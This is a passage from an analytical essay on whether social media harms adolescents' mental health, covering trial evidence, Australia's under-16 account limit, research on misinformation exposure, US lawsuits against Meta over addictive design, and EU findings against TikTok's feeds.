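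Some evidence suggests that people feel trapped by what others do. Haidt and Rausch describe research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to leave an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students imagined that most others on campus were leaving too, the average fell below zero, so on average they would pay to have everybody quit. This fits the first school better than the third, though it measures what students want, not how depressed they are.

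### Quitting with the household

One recent trial comes closer to testing the effect of scale. The Indonesian polling firm SMRC and Princeton University recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals who used social media almost daily. In SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), 399 people were to quit alone for a month, 701 were to quit along with any willing adults in their household, and 402 carried on as usual. The table shows, on scales from 0 to 100, how much more each quitting group changed than the group that carried on.

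| Outcome | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Mood (higher is better) | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression (lower is better) | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Sleep quality (higher is better) | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| All items combined (higher is better) | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The overall gain was twice as large for people who quit with their household, as Felton would expect. But depression, the outcome the minister chose, improved more among those who quit alone. People who quit with their household had statistically significant improvements in anxiety, sleep and the combined score, while for those who quit alone only the improvement in sleep was significant. Each test compared one group of quitters with the people who carried on, so the results don't establish that quitting together works better than quitting alone.

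Only about a third of the other household members stayed off, according to Felton, who calls the trial suggestive. With most of the household still scrolling, the trial was a weak version of a global intervention, and a household may matter less to an adult than a class does to a fifteen-year-old. A trial of whole schools would be a far better test.

### When whole populations go online

Researchers can sometimes study the effects of many people joining social media without running a trial, because new technology reaches some places before others. Haidt and Rausch describe studies of the spread of fast broadband in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, each of which linked its arrival to worse mental health, mostly among the young and especially among girls and women. Fast broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night television, so these studies show the effect of social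 media only if social media caused the change. Haidt and Rausch think this assumption is reasonable. They also mention an American study covering 2000 to 2008 that linked broadband to better mental health, probably because it improved local economies.

The study that best matches Felton's ideal looks at Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. It covers people joining a platform on a large scale. Whole campuses joined at different dates, and symptoms of mental illness rose soon after each arrival. But the users were students aged about 18 and over, few of them used the site on a phone, and it had no recommended videos.

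National trends are harder to interpret. Haidt and Rausch report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report, agree that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. They add that elsewhere young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', though social media is just as common. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a research group, notes that heavier social media use in the United States than in Britain explains only a small part of the difference between the two countries.

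The worldwide comparison fits poorly with the view that social media makes young people unhappy everywhere. But Haidt and Rausch mostly limit their historical claim to Western countries, and social media could do more damage where, for example, family ties are weaker. Felton points out that two causes can strengthen each other. But someone who proposes such a combination after seeing the figures needs new data to test it.

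An ideal trial could show what an age limit would do now, but not how much of the rise in depression since about 2012 was due to social media. Felton illustrates this with a heart operation. A trial can show that the operation raises the chance of survival, but not whether one particular patient survived because of it.

Haidt and Rausch accept that this historical question is the harder one. They answer it by arguing that harms reaching millions of teenagers should show up in national figures. They estimate that if young adults cut down for two weeks, clinical depression among them would fall by about a third. The newest review puts the share of cases prevented by a short worldwide reduction at 17.5%. Both calculations start from an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, so they differ because of the assumptions added to the trial results. Neither estimate can be more reliable than the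 assumption that an effect seen in volunteers over a few weeks would last and extend to the wider population.

Haidt and Rausch's case about direct harms depends much less on statistics. In a survey by a former Instagram employee, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of teenagers have experiences like this. Establishing that the sender of a sexual message caused the recipient to receive it doesn't require a trial, but a trial of safer default settings could show how many such messages a platform could prevent.

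### What groups of experts agree on

A minister who can't judge the trials might ask what most experts think. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to rate 26 claims about smartphones, social media and adolescents. More than nine in ten thought it at least somewhat accurate that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that phone and social media use is associated with attention problems and addictive behaviour. They agreed just as widely that the evidence for policies such as age limits was preliminary. Haidt and Rausch reported the result under a headline saying that most experts share concerns about the effects. The panel did share those concerns, but it agreed mainly on associations, which Odgers could accept while still holding that depression often comes first.

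Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent official reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports used similar types of research but reached different conclusions, and under 1% of their sources overlapped. Because the committees relied on mostly different studies, we can't assume they disagreed because some reasoned better than others, and a minister would learn very little from counting how many of them were worried.

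### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation of the rule with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results after three months.

The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in well-being, and 65.4% thought the age limit had not affected them at all. The share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which eSafety treats as a possible unintended consequence.

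These results provide little evidence about whether social media causes depression, because the limit had barely taken effect. Suppose losing an account improves a child's depression score by 0.2 standard deviations. Only about one child in ten had lost one, so the average across all children would improve by 0.02. If 1,000 children answer the questionnaire twice and their two scores correlate at 0.5, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.03. The regulator also compared November and December, just before the summer holidays, with March and April, when children are back at school. It had no comparison group from a similar country without a limit.

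If Felton is right about scale, the first change to watch for is in what children think their friends are doing, because a child who believes that others have left has less reason to feel trapped. The proportion of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the proportion who thought that children without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%.

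Surveys by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an American non-profit, found more positive results. Most Australian parents and children reported good effects on children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some accounts (FOSI, 2026). FOSI surveyed around 2,000 people, including children up to 17, in each of two waves. Its results may differ from the regulator's because it asked people whether they had seen an improvement, while the regulator asked how they felt now and compared their answers with earlier ones. People who support a law are more likely to notice that it works, and children's support had grown, according to Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia’s social media age minimum*.

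### False posts and public opinion

It is harder to establish what causes a whole society's beliefs than what causes one teenager's mood. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on false and extremist posts and concluded that public debate exaggerates how many people see them, how far algorithms are to blame, and how much of the damage to society they cause.

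Their main complaint is that exposure figures are reported without denominators. Before the 2016 American election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a figure that journalists repeated widely. Those posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Exposure is also very uneven. In the same election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users saw 1,000 such links between them, ten users would see 80 each and the other 990 would average about 0.2 each.

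Budak and colleagues think people mostly find such material because they want it. In one experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order an algorithm chose. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the algorithm. Felton's distinction also applies here, because only the participants' feeds changed. If algorithms affect politics by changing what newspapers print and what candidates say, the participants were still exposed to those effects.

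Budak and colleagues concede that the question of social media's total effect on society is "probably unanswerable", as it is for television, and that news producers may have become more sensational in response to social media. They expect greater harm in countries with weaker news media, where platforms spend less on moderation and researchers have little data. They also want platforms held accountable for the small groups who see the most false and extreme material, because they think violence is most likely to start there.

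Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied in *Nature* the same month that misinformation threatens democracy more than sceptics suppose. In *Science* in 2024, Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts (one of Budak's co-authors) estimated that vaccine-sceptical stories on Facebook that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged ones did. One unflagged story was an accurate newspaper report that a doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. Studies that count visits to untrustworthy websites would miss it, so low exposure to false news doesn't show that few people end up with false beliefs.

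### What would change minds

The most useful experiment would randomly assign whole schools of 13- to 15-year-olds to stay off social media for a year, and have a few pupils in other schools quit alone. If depression fell several times as much in the schools that quit together, sceptics would have to give up the argument from small effects. If both groups improved by the same small amount, and most pupils had really stayed off, Haidt and Rausch could no longer appeal to group effects, at least over a year. They might still reply that the damage happens at 11 or 12, but this would be more convincing if they had said so before the results came in.

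Australia may provide a rougher version of this test, since the regulator has scheduled further surveys for six, 12 and 24 months after the limit began. Haidt and Rausch have predicted "substantial improvements" in mental health if adolescents cut their use on a large scale, but they gave no figure or date, which makes the prediction harder to check. If account-holding falls to, say, 10% and teenage depression still follows the same path as in similar countries without a limit, that would be strong evidence against their prediction. If account-holding falls only to 40%, the results will be weak evidence either way.

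In another experiment, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, is testing the effects of two weeks of reduced social media use in 23 countries, with a projected sample of more than 8,000. If people benefit in rich Western countries but not elsewhere, that would support the idea that social media causes harm in combination with something else. The results can't show what happens when everybody cuts down, because participants do so individually and for only two weeks.

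Budak and colleagues ask platforms for data on the heaviest consumers of misinformation and for experiments that vary particular features. Evidence that a few false posts lastingly change ordinary users' beliefs would undermine their case, while evidence that heavy consumers held the same beliefs before joining the platforms would strengthen it. Neither would show how much voters would trust elections if social media had never existed, because there is no otherwise identical country without it to compare.

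## Does regulating design instead of content avoid the disagreement?

People who say an app injured them can't wait for researchers to run a year-long trial in schools, and their lawyers would rather not argue about which posts are harmful. Instead, they treat the app as a manufactured product, like a car, and blame features the company designed, usually endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the software that recommends the next video. They claim these features caused a personal injury such as depression or an eating disorder. If this works, a court can hold a company responsible for a girl's illness without judging any of the videos she watched.

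### Why American claimants blame features

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from legal responsibility for what other people post. If the girl with the dieting videos sued Instagram over the videos themselves, the company would answer that other users made them. She could try suing those users, but the First Amendment protects most of what they post, and *Brown* shows how much proof of harm American judges demand before a state may restrict speech. She could instead sue over the company's own decisions, such as designing a feed that never ends.

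Companies say the law protects their design decisions too. In Massachusetts, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page. If the comparison holds, the feed is Meta's own speech, and a state that regulates it has to satisfy the First Amendment. The judge pushed back on the comparison, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*.

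A federal judge in California rejected a similar argument in August 2026, in a case about SB 976, a state law that bars companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. The judge refused to block the law and called a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports a later, second refusal.

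The mirror comparison helps California defend its law, but a company could also use it to defend itself in an injury case. If a feed only reflects what a girl already wants to watch, her own interests led her to the dieting videos, not the company's engineering. The weakness in this argument is that a feed, unlike a mirror, also changes what she sees next according to how long she looks.

Whether Section 230 covers design features is still undecided in the main federal litigation. Stanciuc (2026), *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that on 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let about 2,400 lawsuits go ahead without ruling on the point. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the judges held they could not hear Meta's appeal yet, because Section 230 can give a company a defence to liability but not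 immunity from being sued. A company may therefore have to pay for a trial before it wins on Section 230. Mike Masnick, whose posts appear on Techdirt's *Section 230* page, thinks this matters more than it sounds, because the law's main benefit was that it got bogus cases thrown out at the earliest moment.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In the first individual case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, or Kaley, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health struggles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230. During the five-week trial, lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly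 objected that questions were straying into content.

In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by both companies was a "substantial factor" in causing Kaley's harm. California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The coroner in Molly Russell's case similarly found a contribution that was more than minimal. A juror could therefore find against Meta while accepting that Kaley had other troubles and that most teenagers use Instagram without becoming ill.

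The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That is a good objection to the claim that Instagram caused a national rise in depression, but the jury had to decide a much narrower question about one woman and two companies.

Meta then asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that Kaley was addicted to what other people posted, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In early June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too.

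The strategy avoided an argument about what counts as harm, but perhaps because of the injury Kaley claimed rather than the focus on design. She complained of worsening mental health, which hardly anyone doubts can be an injury, so the parties could concentrate on what caused it. A claimant whose only loss was that she had neglected two friends would still have to argue about whether that counts as harm, even if her lawyers challenged only the platform's design and not the videos.

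### New Mexico and the settlements

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 after his office set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. He said sexual content and approaches from predators soon flooded the account. One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties, finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The case therefore rested partly on deception, which a court can judge without deciding whether a platform's features are addictive.

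In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He also ordered mandatory warnings, hidden "like" counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. The comparison suits a judge who wants to leave content alone, because smoke damages lungs regardless of what people think of it, but a feed's effects depend much more on who is watching and what is in it.

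Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, the features that lawyers have blamed most. He wrote that other companies use them too, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he also thought that ordering changes to algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. If so, claimants may be able to win damages over a feature but not a court order to change it.

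Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023 over infinite scroll, notifications and recommendation algorithms. A federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with possible damages that Cobb (2026), in *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement*, puts at up to $1.4 trillion. It ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) lists the main terms, which need a court's approval:

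- Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years and admits no wrongdoing.
- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- Meta will stop showing young users the numbers of likes and reactions.
- Young users can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

More settlements followed in the autumn. A second trial was due in Los Angeles, on claims by S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at about 9, and blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they couldn't control. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. during jury selection. Law360's *Snap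 Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both on 2 November.

| Case | Main accusation | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Features that hooked her as a child | $6 million verdict, which Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico, child safety | Harm to children's mental health, and concealment | $375 million and $567 million; Meta says it will appeal |
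| States' case, Oakland | Addictive features, and lying about the danger | Settlement of up to $18 billion |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | Features that led to compulsive use | Settlements with all four companies |
| New Mexico, privacy | Misleading Facebook users about their data | $25 billion penalty; Meta says it will appeal |

In October, a different New Mexico judge imposed the largest award, a $25 billion penalty over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm harvested Facebook data. The award has little to do with children or addictive design, but Meta's chief legal officer still called the lawsuit "a tax on speech", according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026).

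Juries have tested the design argument very little. Thousands of lawsuits are pending, but Kaley's is the only individual case to reach a jury verdict. The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with every company. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or only because it does not want its executives to testify.

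### Europe's two cases against TikTok

European regulators have less reason to avoid regulating content, because the duties to assess and reduce risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act cover both features and posts. In 2026 the European Commission made two sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, which treat content very differently.

On 6 February the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, without singling out any kind of video (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that these features constantly reward users with something new, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people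 open it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks.

In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

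Then, on 6 November, the European Commission turned to what the TikTok feed shows. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this design can be harmful when the repeated exposure involves, for example, "sadness, isolation or body image". An official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). But the business model is the same when the feed repeatedly recommends sourdough videos, and the Commission did not object to those.

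Neither set of findings is final, and a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) expects the findings to affect other large platforms with similar feeds.

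### Does a feature harm people only through what it shows them?

Meta's argument that Kaley was addicted to other people's posts amounts to a general objection that a feature cannot cause harm apart from the content it delivers. On this view, an endless feed of tide tables would keep nobody awake, and a court that blames the feature is really blaming the posts, which Section 230 forbids. People outside the industry have doubts too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes Meta as "a terrible company" but still warns people who welcomed the verdicts.

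The tide tables show that content is necessary for the harm, but not that the feature makes no difference. A match needs dry grass to start a fire, and we still blame the person who dropped it. To find out what a feature adds, a company could keep the videos the same and give a randomly chosen half of its users a feed that stops after 50 of them. The result goes into a rough formula:

harm from a feature = extra hours it causes × harm done by each extra hour

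A company can measure the extra hours a user spends watching without judging any video. The harm done by each hour is harder to measure because it includes both what the user gave up to watch and what watching did to her.

Suppose that endless scrolling keeps two fifteen-year-olds awake for an extra hour every night, one watching cello lessons and the other dieting videos. A court can take the lost sleep into account without considering what either of them watched. If the girl watching dieting videos also skips breakfast, the feature has done her more harm than it did the cellist, and only the videos can explain the difference. Lawyers who want to leave content alone can therefore claim for the lost sleep but not for the skipped breakfast.

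In other cases they would have nothing to claim. Suppose the girl watches dieting videos for only 20 minutes after school and sleeps well. Endless scrolling has taken almost none of her time or sleep. She could still blame the recommendation software for sending her three months of the same thing, but then she would have to explain why three months of dieting videos is worse than three months of cello lessons, and that requires a judgement about content. The Commission faced the same difficulty in its November findings and accepted it.

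Regulating design instead of content works better for some features than for others. Autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling mainly affect how long people stay, so a regulator can assess them by measuring time spent. Recommendation also determines what people see, and a regulator who ignores the subject of the videos would miss much of what worries parents about it.

Supporters can answer that the time people spend on a platform is enough to justify a rule. A gambling regulator can object to a slot machine that keeps people playing all night without having any view on its pictures. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that features such as autoplay had played "a very important role" in problematic use and, through it, in mental health problems. On this view, compulsive use is the injury, or at least leads to it, whatever the user was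 watching. But the gambling comparison is limited, because nearly everybody counts a gambler's lost money as a loss, while people disagree about how much a teenager loses by spending an evening on social media.

### Is "addiction" a neutral term?

Lawyers and regulators often use the word addiction to show that time on social media was badly spent. The word sounds like a medical finding, and Haslam and his colleagues found that psychologists have stretched it from drugs to gaming and the internet. The nearest official diagnosis is the World Health Organization's gaming disorder, in which people lose control over gaming, give it priority over other parts of life and carry on despite negative consequences, to a degree that significantly impairs them. Somebody has to decide which consequences are negative and which parts of life should come first. A girl who neglects her friends to practise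 the cello for five hours a day may meet much of this description, but we don't usually diagnose her with a disorder.

The Commission's indicators are easier to measure but show less. A boy who opens an app 80 times a day may be unable to stop, or he may be messaging his grandmother in hospital. Late-night use is a better sign because most people agree that children need sleep, but that is still a value judgement, if an easy one.

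A test based on people's own standards would be more neutral, though it would still involve a value judgement. Researchers could ask users each morning how long they intend to spend on an app and compare the answers with what they do. If a woman plans half an hour and spends two hours, day after day, and says she regrets it, we can call her use compulsive without having a view about how she ought to live. The test also fits Mill's respect for an adult's own judgement. But people also break their resolutions about novels and exercise, and it is a value judgement to treat her morning plan as a truer expression of what she wants than her evening choice. A fifteen-year-old who likes dieting videos and never planned to stop watching them would also pass the test, even if the videos were harming her.

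Time limits raise the same problem. Meta agreed with the states on a default of two hours a day, while Biedscheid's 90 hours a month comes to about three. No measurement shows which amount is right for a teenager. Both limits also treat an hour of dieting videos the same as an hour talking to a friend who has moved abroad. Ignoring content makes a time limit easier to defend in an American court, but it makes the limit a crude protection against any particular harm.

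### Measuring harm under a court's supervision

After an order or settlement, courts still have to check whether changes to an app help. In 2025, before any of these verdicts, *Social Media Harm Abatement* proposed that court orders and settlements require platforms to supply data, including the results of experiments, so that outsiders could track specific harms for years. The scheme would make the results public and protect the privacy of the people whose data it used. The settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor, so part of the idea may soon be in use.

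The proposal follows earlier cases over dangerous products. Forty-six American states settled with cigarette makers, and courts also oversaw agreements with the e-cigarette company Juul and with distributors of opioid painkillers. Settlements can achieve things that laws cannot. The tobacco companies, for example, accepted marketing limits similar to ones that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law. Meta's optional non-personalised feed may be another example, since Meta agreed to it although Biedscheid would not order changes to recommendations.

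The authors recommend that courts consider surveys of users as well as companies' counts of rule-breaking posts, because the counts miss "borderline" material that breaks no rule and may attract more attention. Instagram had run such surveys, and a lawsuit made the results public. In a single week, 21% of users aged 13 to 15 saw content that made them feel worse about themselves, 19% received unwanted sexually explicit content, 8% saw content that encouraged or depicted self-harm and 4% were offered drugs.

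These figures would give a court far better information than it has now, but the court would still have to decide what to do with them. Suppose a new design lowers the share who feel worse about themselves from 21% to 18% and raises the share who receive an offer of drugs from 4% to 5%. Among a million young users, 30,000 fewer would feel worse in a given week and 10,000 more would receive offers of drugs. Whether that is progress depends on how many cases of feeling worse equal one offer of drugs, which no survey can determine. The court could avoid most of the argument by tracking only offers of drugs and sexual approaches, but it would then miss the slow effects on mood and body image that led many families to sue.

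The court would also need a baseline, such as Instagram's own past or rival apps, and someone would have to choose the level of harm at which supervision ends. That level can't be zero for an app that lets teenagers talk to each other, because some of them will always be unkind.

A legislature could make these choices in public, but in a lawsuit the parties make them, usually in private and under time pressure. The proposal acknowledges that the public and experts have fewer opportunities to test court-based rules than legislation, and it cites results that should worry a judge. Researchers have criticised the tobacco settlement for doing too little to reduce the harm from smoking, and critics have blamed parts of the opioid settlement for making it harder to distribute medicines that treat opioid addiction. The proposal was published before the cases ended so that people outside the courtroom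 could argue about it. That might help with the technical details, but it would help less with deciding whether to focus on hurt feelings or offers of drugs, unless the judge or the parties also asked parents and teenagers what they would choose.
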